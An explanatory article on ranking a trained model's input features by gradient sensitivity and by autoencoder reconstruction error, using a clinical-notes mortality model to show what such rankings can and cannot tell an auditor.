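# Ranking features by gradient sensitivity and reconstruction error to audit trained models

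## What does it mean to explain a model by ranking its features?

Feature ranking explains a trained machine-learning model by scoring each of its inputs and sorting them by score. A person then reads the sorted list in place of the model. Of the dozens of methods researchers have proposed, two suit models that compress their input before making a prediction. Gradient sensitivity measures how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each input, and reconstruction error measures how well a network can restore each input after compressing it. People who audit models for hospitals, regulators or developers use these lists to look for faults that accuracy scores don't reveal.

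A hospital might ask an auditor to check a neural network that predicts which patients will die during their stay. The network takes a count of each word in a patient's notes, from a vocabulary of many thousands, and outputs a probability of death. The auditor may well have the network's weights, the numbers set by training, but still learn very little from reading them. In an older statistical model such as logistic regression, each input has one coefficient, whose sign and size show which way and how strongly that input pushes the prediction. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024), an introduction for health researchers, contrasts such models with neural networks, which have no single coefficient for each input. A word's count feeds into many intermediate units, which mix it with the counts of other words and pass the results to further units. The effect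 of any one weight therefore depends on the rest of the network and the rest of the note.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that trained networks are hard to understand because they are hard to compress into a short description. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe. Nobody knows a comparably short list for judging a position in Go, and a network that plays Go well has to contain all that detail. The code that trains an image-recognition network can run to fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to follow it. The trained network has millions of weights, and even with access to all of them, nobody could say how it tells a cat from a dog. Researchers have since become much better at isolating individual components and testing what they do, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability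 Needs a Logic of Inference*, still see a gap between observing a component and understanding the computation it belongs to.

Ranking a network's features falls far short of understanding the network. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations of this kind to ordinary statistics such as the mean. Both reduce a large object to a few numbers, and both are useful only to someone who knows which question they can be used to answer. A town's mean income, for example, answers only one of many questions about the town.

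### The parts of the model

A feature is one input variable, such as a blood pressure reading or the brightness of a pixel. Here, each feature is the count of one word.

The hospital's network works in two stages. *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes* (Sushil, Šuster and colleagues, 2018) used both methods to rank the features of a similar two-stage network. The first stage, the encoder, turns thousands of word counts into a much shorter vector, perhaps a few hundred numbers long, called the patient's representation. A single number in it need not stand for any particular word, but patients with similar notes should have similar vectors. The second stage is a classifier, a model that assigns its input to one of several categories. It receives only the representation, from which it computes the probabilities of "died" and "survived".

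The encoder is the half of an autoencoder network that turns the input into a restricted code. The other half, the decoder, reconstructs the input from that code. Training an autoencoder requires no labels, so developers can use every note they hold without knowing which patients died. If a patient's notes contain "dialysis" four times and the decoder returns a count of 3.9, the reconstruction error for that word is small. If it returns 0.5, the error is large, and the code has apparently lost most of what the notes contained about dialysis.

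A gradient is the slope of the predicted risk with respect to one word's count, or how steeply the risk rises or falls when that count changes slightly. If raising the count of "sepsis" from 2 to 2.1 lifts a patient's predicted risk from 30% to 31%, while the same step for "ankle" leaves it at 30%, then "sepsis" ranks above "ankle" for that patient. Real word counts are whole numbers, but the network also accepts fractional inputs. When the model has two stages, the calculation combines the slope of the risk with respect to the representation and the slope of the representation with respect to the word count.

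That comparison gives a local ranking, which covers a single input. A global ranking summarises many inputs, for instance by averaging the steepness of each word's slope over all patients admitted in a year. The two can differ a good deal. For example, "snakebite" might rank first for one patient but very low globally.

A feature's attribution is a number that expresses its part in the output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the term only for dividing a single prediction among the features. They treat explanation as a broader category that also includes similar past cases and accounts of what would have changed the result. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. Many methods, for example, compare the patient with a reference input, and a different reference can produce a different ranking. Reconstruction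 error is not an attribution in this sense, because it is calculated without using the output.

### Four questions behind one list

Ranked lists of features tend to have headings such as "most important features", but "important" is vague enough to cover at least four questions. The drug name "scopolamine" illustrates how they differ. Doctors prescribe scopolamine patches to terminally ill patients to reduce secretions in the airway, and *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* mentions the patch as a case where a model associated a treatment with high risk. This example assumes that the word "scopolamine" also appears in the notes that go into the hospital's network.

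Reconstruction error can help an auditor check what the representation retains, such as whether the short vector still records that a patient's notes mentioned scopolamine. If the decoder restores the word accurately both for patients who have it and for those who do not, the vector has kept that information. A small average error is not enough to show this, because a decoder that always returned zero would also score well on a word that hardly any patient has. A large error does not prove that the information was lost, since another decoder might recover it.

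Whether the output responds to the word is a separate question, which gradient sensitivity addresses. A vector can faithfully preserve a patient's sex even if the classifier does not use it. One of Hu and colleagues' principles for studying networks is to distinguish the information a network represents from the information it uses. The same distinction matters for the internal activations of language models.

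Neither ranking shows how the prediction would change if a feature changed substantially. A note may mention scopolamine and other palliative drugs so often that the predicted risk is already 99%. Adding or removing one mention hardly changes the prediction, so the slope is close to zero, yet removing every mention might lower the risk to 40%. Bordt and colleagues list inferring "irrelevant" from "zero attribution" as a common misreading. To measure the effect of a large change, the auditor has to edit the note and run the model again. Even then, the edited note may combine a terminal diagnosis with no palliative care, which no ward would ever produce, and the model's output for such a note may reveal little about its behaviour on real ones.

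A feature ranking reveals even less about what causes the outcome in patients. Patients given the patch die of the illness that led to palliative care, not of the patch itself. Deleting "scopolamine" from the record might lower the predicted risk, but withholding the patch would leave the patient just as ill. Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020), in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, complain that practitioners routinely confuse a feature's importance in a model with its isolated effect on the outcome, including when they want medical insight. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) captures part of this distinction by classifying scores as local or global, and as explaining the model or the data. Even a score that explains the data need not identify a cause. Wright and colleagues give the same caution about their own example, in which curves of predicted heart-disease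 risk against blood pressure describe the model they trained, not what would happen to a patient whose blood pressure fell.

### What an auditor wants from the list

Auditors usually have more practical aims for a ranking than understanding the model, such as finding shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the available data for reasons unrelated to the intended task. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a procedure for checking clinical systems, gives the example of a skin-cancer detector that picks up the marks surgeons draw on the skin instead of the lesion. Such a detector could score well on images from the hospital that supplied its training data and then fail in a clinic where patients' skin is unmarked. Accuracy measured at the original hospital would not reveal the problem, but a dermatologist can see it at once if the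 ink pixels rank high.

A related fault is label leakage, in which the input contains information that exists only because the outcome has already happened or become all but certain. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, develops septic shock, and days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. Early in the stay, the record contains only the abdominal pain. A model that receives all the diagnostic codes from the end of the stay has the cardiac arrest among its inputs, so its accurate prediction is of no use to the clinicians treating the patient. Free text can also leak the outcome. *From Sentiment to Signal* points out that wording about comfort care or a family meeting follows from a decision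 clinicians have already made. A ranking can bring such words to the auditor's attention, but it doesn't show when they were written. "Palliative" might come from a note on the day of admission or on the day of death, so the auditor also needs the time stamps.

Rankings also help auditors investigate individual mistakes. When the network gives a low risk to a patient who then dies, an auditor can use a local ranking to decide where to start looking. The prediction may depend, for example, on words about a routine operation. Sushil and colleagues cite error analysis as a reason for extracting ranked features, along with the chance to explore when something unexpected ranks high. Liu and colleagues distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to malfunction under particular conditions. They would also count a correct output as an error if the system reached it by a flawed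 route. An auditor can't detect that kind of error from accuracy figures alone and needs some view of what the output depends on.

The auditor may also want to check a provider's claims, for instance that a mortality model relies on physiology or that it ignores ethnicity. A ranking is weaker evidence for this purpose. Bordt and colleagues stress that a zero attribution for ethnicity does not make a classifier fair. A postcode or a preferred language can stand in for the missing variable. They recommend measuring fairness directly, since measures for it already exist. They also consider it a misreading to believe that explanation methods reliably identify spurious correlations, which matters for finding shortcuts too. A suspicious word near the top of the list gives the auditor something to test, but the absence of such words is poor evidence that the model has no shortcut.

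### What the auditor can get at

An auditor can run only those of these checks that the provider's level of access allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts terms from software testing to describe kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, internal activations and gradients, and lets the auditor train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for access to the training data, code and documentation, where an auditor would look for the dates of those notes.

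With white-box access, an auditor needs only one backward pass through the network to get the slope of the predicted risk for every word in a patient's notes. An auditor who can only query the model has to estimate each slope separately, by changing one word's count slightly and measuring how far the risk moves. That takes roughly one extra query per word, so a local ranking over a vocabulary of 50,000 words takes about 50,000 queries for a single patient. The method also depends on what the system accepts and returns. If it accepts only raw text, the smallest possible change is a whole word, and if it returns "high risk" or "low risk" with no probability, most small changes will have no visible effect. Casper and colleagues, writing about attacks on models, describe such estimates as an inefficient way to get gradients that are trivial to compute with white-box access.

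An auditor who can only query the model cannot compute reconstruction error, because the model returns a risk score and no restored input to compare with the original. Even full access to the deployed model may not be enough, since prediction needs only the encoder and the classifier, and the provider may have deleted the decoder after training. The auditor would then have to train a new decoder on suitable notes, and the errors would partly depend on that decoder's quality.

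*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and lets the auditor keep querying it. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that this access is useful, but they think it is not enough for rigorous work. They suggest that providers who fear their weights will leak offer an interface that lets auditors run white-box procedures without being able to copy the model.

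An auditor who can only query the model can still test directly what a substantial change to the input would do. For example, deleting every mention of scopolamine from a note and comparing the two predicted risks takes two queries and no gradients. A hospital that has bought its model may have only this level of access. It cannot alter the system in response to what it finds, as Liu and colleagues say of users generally, but it can change the circumstances in which its staff use the model.

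## How does gradient sensitivity rank features?

Gradient sensitivity is a partial derivative: the slope of an output with respect to one feature while all the other features stay fixed. If oₖ is output k of the model, such as the probability of death, and zᵢ is the value of feature i, the sensitivity of that output to that feature is

sₖᵢ = ∂oₖ/∂zᵢ

The comparison of "sepsis" with "ankle" approximated this slope using a step of 0.1 in a word count. The exact slope, or derivative, is the value that the ratio of the two changes approaches as the step shrinks towards zero. A local ranking sorts features by the absolute size of their slopes.

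### From pruning to saliency maps

In the 1990s, researchers often wanted these slopes so they could shrink small networks. *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis* (Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada, 1995) used them to measure how much each input mattered. *A sensitivity analysis algorithm for pruning feedforward neural networks* (Engelbrecht and Cloete, 1996) used them for pruning, which means removing units that a network can do without. *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Engelbrecht, 1999) explains the reasoning. In a Taylor expansion, the effect of a small change Δ in an input is the slope times Δ, plus terms in Δ², Δ³ and so on, which become negligible as Δ shrinks. If the slope is close to zero on all the training data, small changes in that input hardly affect the output, and the developer can try removing that input.

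After pruning a network, the developer retrains the smaller version and goes back to the old one if the error on test data grows too much. An auditor who only reads the ranked list has no such check for whether the list is misleading. Some researchers still used the lists this way. Engelbrecht's review of earlier work includes Guo and Uhrig, who looked for the variables with the most influence on lost electricity production at a nuclear power plant, and Modai and colleagues, who did the same for the short-term outcome of psychiatric disorders.

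How well such a list describes real power plants or patients depends on how closely the network's slopes match the real ones. Engelbrecht tested this on functions with known slopes. In one experiment, 50 networks learned the curve sin(2π(1 − z²)), each from its own sample of points. On test data, the average correlation with the true values was 0.96 for the networks' outputs and 0.93 for their slopes. The slopes were slightly less accurate even though the problem was easy, with one input and no noise. An auditor of the model itself can ignore this error, because the audit concerns the network's own slopes, which software can compute exactly.

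In 2013 Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied the same derivative to image classifiers. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a linear approximation. Close to one image, the score for a class such as "dog" behaves like a sum of the pixel values weighted by their gradients. A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, so the method uses the largest of the three absolute gradients as that pixel's brightness in a "saliency map". A saliency map covers one image and one class, whereas Engelbrecht's ranking pooled all the training examples and outputs.

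### Two networks in a row

Write R for the representation that the hospital's encoder passes to its classifier. A small change in one word's count shifts every number in R that depends on that word. Each of those shifts then moves the output. The slope along one path, from word i through entry m of the representation to output k, is the product of the slopes of its two stages. The total effect is the sum over all M entries:

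∂oₖ/∂zᵢ = Σₘ (∂oₖ/∂Rₘ) × (∂Rₘ/∂zᵢ), for m = 1 to M

This is the ordinary chain rule, and it gives the same answer as treating the encoder and classifier as one long network. A toy model with three features and a representation of two numbers shows the arithmetic:

R₁ = 0.5 z₁ + 0.1 z₂

R₂ = −0.2 z₁ + 0.4 z₃

output = 2 R₁ + R₂

Feature z₁ reaches the output by two paths. The path through R₁ contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and the path through R₂ contributes 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2, so its sensitivity is 0.8. Feature z₂ reaches the output only through R₁, with sensitivity 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and z₃ only through R₂, with sensitivity 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The ranking is z₁, z₃, z₂.

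Sushil and colleagues, who proposed this two-network calculation for clinical notes, omit the sum over the entries of the representation from their printed formula. It multiplies ∂oₖ/∂Rᵢ by ∂Rᵢ/∂zᵢ, using the same i for the word and for the entry of the representation. They can't have computed this, because their vocabulary had 71,001 words and their representation had 800 numbers, so more than 70,000 words would have had no matching entry. In the toy model, the printed formula would give z₁ a sensitivity of 1.0 and z₂ a sensitivity of 0, because z₂ does not affect R₂. The sensitivity of z₃ would be undefined, because there is no R₃. Engelbrecht's formula for a network with one hidden layer includes the sum, and standard software for computing gradients adds up the paths automatically. The error is probably only in the printed formula, but code written from that formula would need the sum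 added.

The toy model is linear, so its slopes are the same for every patient. Real encoders are nonlinear. Sushil and colleagues used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a single sigmoid layer, the slope of Rₘ with respect to zᵢ is Rₘ(1 − Rₘ) times the weight that connects them. This slope is largest when Rₘ is 0.5 and close to zero when Rₘ is near 0 or 1, so the same word can have a steep slope for one patient and almost none for another.

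### From one patient to many

To get a global ranking, Sushil and colleagues follow Engelbrecht's recipe. For each feature and each output class they take the root mean square of the slopes over n patients, and they then keep the largest value over the classes:

Sₖᵢ = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²) / n]

φᵢ = the largest Sₖᵢ over all classes k

Here s₁ to sₙ are the slopes of output k with respect to feature i for patients 1 to n, and φᵢ is the score that determines the feature's rank. With one patient, the root mean square is the absolute value of the slope.

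Engelbrecht avoids a plain average because large positive and negative slopes can cancel. Suppose "warfarin", a drug that prevents blood clots, has a slope of +0.3 for patients with a head injury and −0.3 for an equal number of patients with a clot in the lung. The average is zero, but the root mean square is 0.3, so the word still ranks near the top.

Squaring also discards the sign, so the ranking doesn't distinguish words that raise the predicted risk from words that lower it. Taking the maximum discards the class that produced the score. When Sushil and colleagues predicted which of 20 diagnostic categories a patient belonged to, a word could rank high because of one category, but you couldn't tell which from the score alone. With only two classes, such as "died" and "survived", the maximum makes no difference if their probabilities add up to one, because their slopes are then equal and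 opposite. An auditor can preserve both the sign and the class by keeping the signed slopes for each patient and class, and pooling them only at the end.

Pooling also hides features that matter for only a few patients. If a word has a slope of 0.8 for one patient in a thousand and zero for the rest, its root mean square is about 0.025, so it ranks below a word with a slope of 0.05 for everybody. *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a family of averages, each computed by raising the absolute slopes to a power α, taking the mean, and then taking the α-th root. An α of 1 gives the mean absolute slope, and an α of 2 gives the root mean square. As α grows, the steepest slopes count for more, and in the limit the average equals the steepest absolute slope.

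Their test case was a formula in which one variable enters as a tenth of its cube root, which is very steep near zero and nearly flat elsewhere. On 50,000 random points, the root mean square and SHAP, a method described below, both gave this variable much less importance than the two other variables that mattered. The variable's score rose rapidly once α passed 4. Scores at high α are probably more useful than the root mean square to an auditor looking for a shortcut that affects one ward or one rare diagnosis, although a single odd record can determine the maximum. Pizarroso and colleagues also describe a simpler aid, which is to report the mean and standard deviation of the signed slopes. A mean near zero with a large standard deviation would reveal the warfarin case.

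### Zero values and units

The slope does not depend on whether a patient has the feature. For a patient with z₁ = 0, z₂ = 3 and z₃ = 1, the toy model's output is 1.0 and the sensitivities are still 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. Feature z₁ ranks first even though its value is zero, because a small increase in z₁ would change the output the most. This is how words missing from a patient's notes could top some of the lists that Sushil and colleagues published.

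A variant, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. For the same patient it gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so z₂ now ranks first and z₁ last. The scores add up to the output of 1.0, which always happens when a model is linear and has no constant term, but not in general. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) describes the method as a linear approximation with zero as its implicit reference point, and warns that it can be inaccurate for strongly curved functions such as survival predictions.

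Both lists are valid. The plain slopes show what the output would respond to, while gradient times input roughly divides the current output among the values the patient has. But gradient times input always gives absent features a score of zero, even though an absence can be informative. For example, a model may well lower an intensive-care patient's predicted risk because the notes never mention a ventilator, but "ventilator" would still score zero.

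Ranking by slope also depends on the units of each feature. Suppose z₁ is the length of a wound in centimetres. If the hospital records it in millimetres instead, every value becomes ten times as large, and an equivalent model needs a coefficient a tenth as large. The slope falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and z₁ drops from first place to last, even though the predictions are the same. Gradient times input avoids this problem because the factor of ten in the value cancels the factor of a tenth in the slope.

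Sushil and colleagues fed their encoder TF-IDF scores, which usually multiply a word's frequency in one patient's notes by a weight that is larger for words that appear in fewer patients' notes. One unit of TF-IDF can therefore represent a different number of mentions for different words. If "snakebite" has a weight of 8 and "pain" a weight of 1, and both have the same slope per unit of TF-IDF, one more mention of "snakebite" moves the prediction eight times as far. The two words would tie in a ranking by TF-IDF slope, but "snakebite" would rank higher by slope per mention.

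Engelbrecht requires rescaling whenever the ranges of inputs and outputs differ, and Pizarroso and colleagues advise developers to normalise the variables before training. Rescaling stops the ranking from depending on whether a feature is measured in centimetres or millimetres, but the auditor still has to decide what size of change in one feature is comparable to a change in another. For example, if a word appears once in the notes of one patient in 10,000, its count has a range of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. Multiplying slopes by the range leaves the word's score unchanged, while multiplying by the standard deviation cuts it to about a hundredth. I expect most rare words to drop from the top of the ranking when the standard deviation is used, however strongly the model responds to them.

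### When the slope is flat

The palliative-care patient with a predicted risk of 99% illustrates a more serious weakness, called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reduce it to a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function f is 0 at x = 0, rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though x is the only variable and accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1.

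Some saturation comes from the last step of a classifier, which turns a score into a probability. With two classes, the slope of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the slope of the score. That factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. It doesn't change the order of features for a single patient, because every slope shrinks by the same factor. But in a global ranking, patients near 50% count about 25 times as much as patients near 99%, and more than 600 times as much if the slopes are squared, so the ranking mostly reflects borderline patients. Using the score instead of the probability removes this imbalance, and Sarpong and Commey define attribution for classifiers with several classes in terms of the score. Using the score does not help with units that are flat deeper inside the network.

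Sundararajan and colleagues responded with integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the slope along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the function's full rise.

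This illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′). Computers approximate the integral by a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. If the total is off, the auditor adds more points. But a correct total does not prove that it is divided correctly among the features. Wang and colleagues note that a single prediction gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many sets of attributions satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the choice with further requirements, such as equal treatment of features that play identical roles. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no method can meet every reasonable requirement at once.

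The result also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets an attribution of ½. From (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a prediction near zero and no recognisable content, such as a black image. Clinical data often lack an obvious equivalent. Langbein and colleagues point out that a laboratory value of zero may itself indicate a medical condition. For a model of notes, an empty record would represent a patient with no notes, which is not the same as a neutral input.

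The choice of baseline affects how absent words score. If the baseline is an empty note, a missing word matches the baseline and scores zero, as it does in gradient times input. If the baseline is an average patient, a missing word can have a nonzero score. In the toy model, if the average patient has z₁ = z₂ = z₃ = 1, the attributions for the patient above are −0.8, 0.4 and 0. The missing feature ranks first again, and the negative sign now shows that its absence lowered the output.

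### SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and SHAP

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the slopes at the noisy copies. This evens out slopes that jump erratically between nearly identical inputs. It helps with saturation only if the noise moves some copies onto the steep part of the function. At x = 2 in the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves about one copy in 44 below x = 1, so the average slope is only about 0.02.

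DeepLIFT replaces the derivative at each unit with a ratio, the change in the unit's output between baseline and input divided by the change in the unit's input, and passes these ratios backwards through the layers. Because the ratio covers the whole change from baseline to input, it can be nonzero even where the derivative is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores depend on how the developer built the network. They constructed two networks that return the same output for every input and showed that DeepLIFT attributes those outputs differently, whereas ordinary gradients are the same for both.

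In its basic form, SHAP scores features with a rule from game theory instead of the slope. It starts with every feature absent, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. Absent features take stand-in values from either a fixed baseline or other patients. Exact scores require the output for every subset of features, which is 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, or about a million for 20, so practical versions approximate them. KernelSHAP samples subsets and fits a weighted regression to the results, so it works for an auditor who can only query the model. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn at random from the data.

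The table compares the scores for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, using 0 as the baseline for methods that need one. One forward pass computes the output, and one backward pass then gives its slope with respect to every feature.

| Method | Score at x = 2 | Cost for one patient and one output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
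| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per noisy copy |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| SHAP, exact | 1 | 2ᵈ forward passes |

Methods that give the same attributions for this function can give different ones for others. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while SHAP's rule splits it equally. They concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

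Langbein and colleagues recently adapted several of these methods to networks that predict a patient's chance of surviving to each of many points in time, so each feature gets a curve of scores instead of a single number. They class the plain gradient and SmoothGrad as measures of output sensitivity, not as attributions. On simulated patients, for whom they had set the true effects, the gradient-based methods recovered the size and direction of those effects. Their version of GradientSHAP, which uses other patients as baselines, offered a better compromise between speed and accuracy than an existing sampling-based SHAP method for survival models. They measured accuracy by completeness, which is how closely the scores add up to the difference they are supposed to explain.

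Because a ranking depends on so many choices, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions. An auditor who receives a ranking from a model's provider would need to know at least the units of the features, the output that the provider differentiated, any baseline used, and the rule for pooling patients.

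## What does a ranking by reconstruction error measure?

A ranking by reconstruction error sorts features by how closely an autoencoder restores them. For feature i, the score is the mean squared difference between original and restored values over n patients:

Eᵢ = [(x₁ᵢ − x̂₁ᵢ)² + (x₂ᵢ − x̂₂ᵢ)² + … + (xₙᵢ − x̂ₙᵢ)²] / n

Here xⱼᵢ is the value of feature i for patient j, and x̂ⱼᵢ is the value the decoder returns. The feature with the smallest Eᵢ counts as the best encoded.

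### Corrupt, encode, decode, compare

Sushil and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder. During training, the software sets a random share of each patient's word scores to zero. The encoder turns the damaged list into a code, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the original list from that code. For example, a patient's scores for "dialysis", "catheter" and "fracture" might be 4, 2 and 0. If the software sets the first score to zero and the decoder returns 3, 2.1 and 0.2, the squared errors relative to the original scores are 1, 0.01 and 0.04. The ranking sorts the words by their average squared error over all patients.

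In this example the score for "dialysis" was missing, so the decoder must have inferred the word from the others. Error on damaged inputs therefore depends partly on how predictable a word is from the rest of the notes. Error on intact inputs measures more directly what the code keeps. An auditor who receives such a ranking needs to know which kind of input the provider used.

The choice of patients and layer also matters. Sushil and colleagues averaged the error over the patients in the training data, which favours words that the network has memorised. Patients the network has never processed would give a fairer test. The researchers also measured the error at the first layer of a stacked autoencoder, where each later layer trains as a separate autoencoder on the previous layer's codes. The classifier receives the last layer's code, so if the stack has more than one layer, the first layer's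 error doesn't measure what the later layers lose.

### Why rare words look well encoded

A decoder that ignores a rare word can still have a small error on it, because always returning a feature's mean gives an error equal to that feature's variance. If a word is coded as present (1) or absent (0), and a share p of patients have it, the variance is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0.

Suppose word A occurs in 1 patient in 1,000 and the autoencoder has learned nothing about it. The decoder returns 0.001 for everybody, and the error is about 0.001. Word B occurs in 400 patients in 1,000, so its variance is 0.24. If the autoencoder captures 80% of that variance, the error is the remaining 20%, or 0.048. The raw ranking puts A well ahead of B, with an error 48 times smaller. Dividing each error by the feature's variance corrects this:

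normalised error of feature i = Eᵢ / Var(xᵢ)

| Word | Variance | Variance captured | Raw error | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in 1 patient in 1,000 | 0.001 | none | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| B, in 400 patients in 1,000 | 0.24 | 80% | 0.048 | 0.2 |

A normalised error of 0 means perfect restoration, and 1 means the decoder does no better than predicting the mean. One minus the normalised error is the share of variance explained, which *Learning biologically-interpretable latent representations for gene expression data* uses to judge how well a code preserves gene activity. Sushil and colleagues ranked words by raw error, which rose with word frequency, as expected from the arithmetic.

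The normalised error is unreliable for very rare words. Sushil and colleagues set aside 3,081 patients for testing. A word as rare as A would occur in about three of them, so the result would depend almost entirely on those three. If it occurred in none, the variance would be zero and the ratio undefined. The auditor can also average the error over only the patients who have the word. For word A, this average is 0.998, which shows that the word is poorly reconstructed.

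Normalising after training changes the ranking but not the autoencoder. Training usually minimises the sum of the raw squared errors, so learning word B can reduce the error by up to 0.24, and learning word A by at most 0.001. A developer could rescale every word to the same variance before training. Restoring a misspelling that occurs in five notes could then reduce the error as much as restoring "bleed".

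### No classifier in the calculation

Sushil and colleagues passed their patient representations to separate classifiers for six tasks, including predicting in-hospital death and the patient's gender. Eᵢ doesn't depend on any classifier's output, so all six tasks share one reconstruction ranking, which can't show which words matter to one classifier but not another.

A classifier may use a feature even if the feature's reconstruction error is large. Suppose the code records whether a patient's notes mention dialysis, but not how often. The decoder returns a typical count for every dialysis patient and is far off for those with dozens of mentions. The code still contains enough information for a classifier that depends only on whether the patient had dialysis. The gene-expression paper warns of the opposite case, in which the error is low but the code has lost the information that predicts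 disease or response to treatment. Its evaluation therefore also tests how well models predict such outcomes from the code.

In *PAUSE*, Janizek, Spiro and colleagues (2023) found a concrete example of this gap by ranking the entries of an autoencoder's code instead of the input features. Principal component analysis (PCA), a linear compression method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, provides such a ranking automatically, but deep autoencoders do not. The study mainly used autoencoders in which each part of the code stands for a known biological pathway, a group of genes that work together. Its method divides the reduction in reconstruction error among the pathways, using the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP or a close relative of it. To test the ranking, they replaced the codes of the top pathways with averages. On three single-cell datasets, the error rose faster than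 with rankings from other methods.

One of those datasets contained blood cells, some of which researchers had treated with interferon beta, a protein that activates immune defences. The pathway for a related protein, interferon gamma, was among the ten that best distinguished treated from untreated cells, but not among the ten that contributed most to reconstruction. A difference can be reliable enough for a classifier to use even if it accounts for little of the total variation.

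Some methods do use labels. Massi, Gasperoni and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Selection for Imbalanced Data with Deep Sparse Autoencoders Ensemble*, select features for problems where one outcome is rare. They train many autoencoders on the common class only, such as patients without a complication, then test them on both classes. The features whose reconstruction error increases most for the rare class rank first. This ranking shows where the two classes differ, which is useful for choosing inputs, but an existing classifier may depend on other differences.

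*Explaining predictive factors in patient pathways using autoencoders* (De Oliveira, Prodel and colleagues, 2022) uses the autoencoder itself as the classifier, to predict which patients would die soon after receiving an implanted defibrillator. In one version, the network learns to reproduce the records of patients who died soon after the implant and to invert everyone else's, turning ones into zeros and zeros into ones. The predicted risk is one minus the mean squared error, so it is higher when the network reproduces a record more accurately. Reconstruction error does carry information about the prediction here, because the developers trained the network that way.

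### Explaining one unusual record

Many developers use reconstruction error to find anomalies. They train an autoencoder on normal records, flag any new record with a large total error, and list the features with the largest errors as the explanation. One weakness of this local ranking is that an abnormal value in one feature can produce errors in others.

Suppose three laboratory values always stand in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2 in healthy patients. An autoencoder needs only one number to encode them. The best linear autoencoder computes the code (6x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃)/7 and multiplies it by 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7 to restore the three values. It restores the record (6, 3, 2) perfectly. If a laboratory fault raises the first value to 13, the code rises from 7 to 13 and all three restored values rise with it.

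| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Restored | 11.1 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Squared error | 3.4 | 6.6 | 2.9 |

The second value has the largest error although it is correct. Someone who looked at the record itself would notice that the second and third values still have their usual ratio and would suspect the first.

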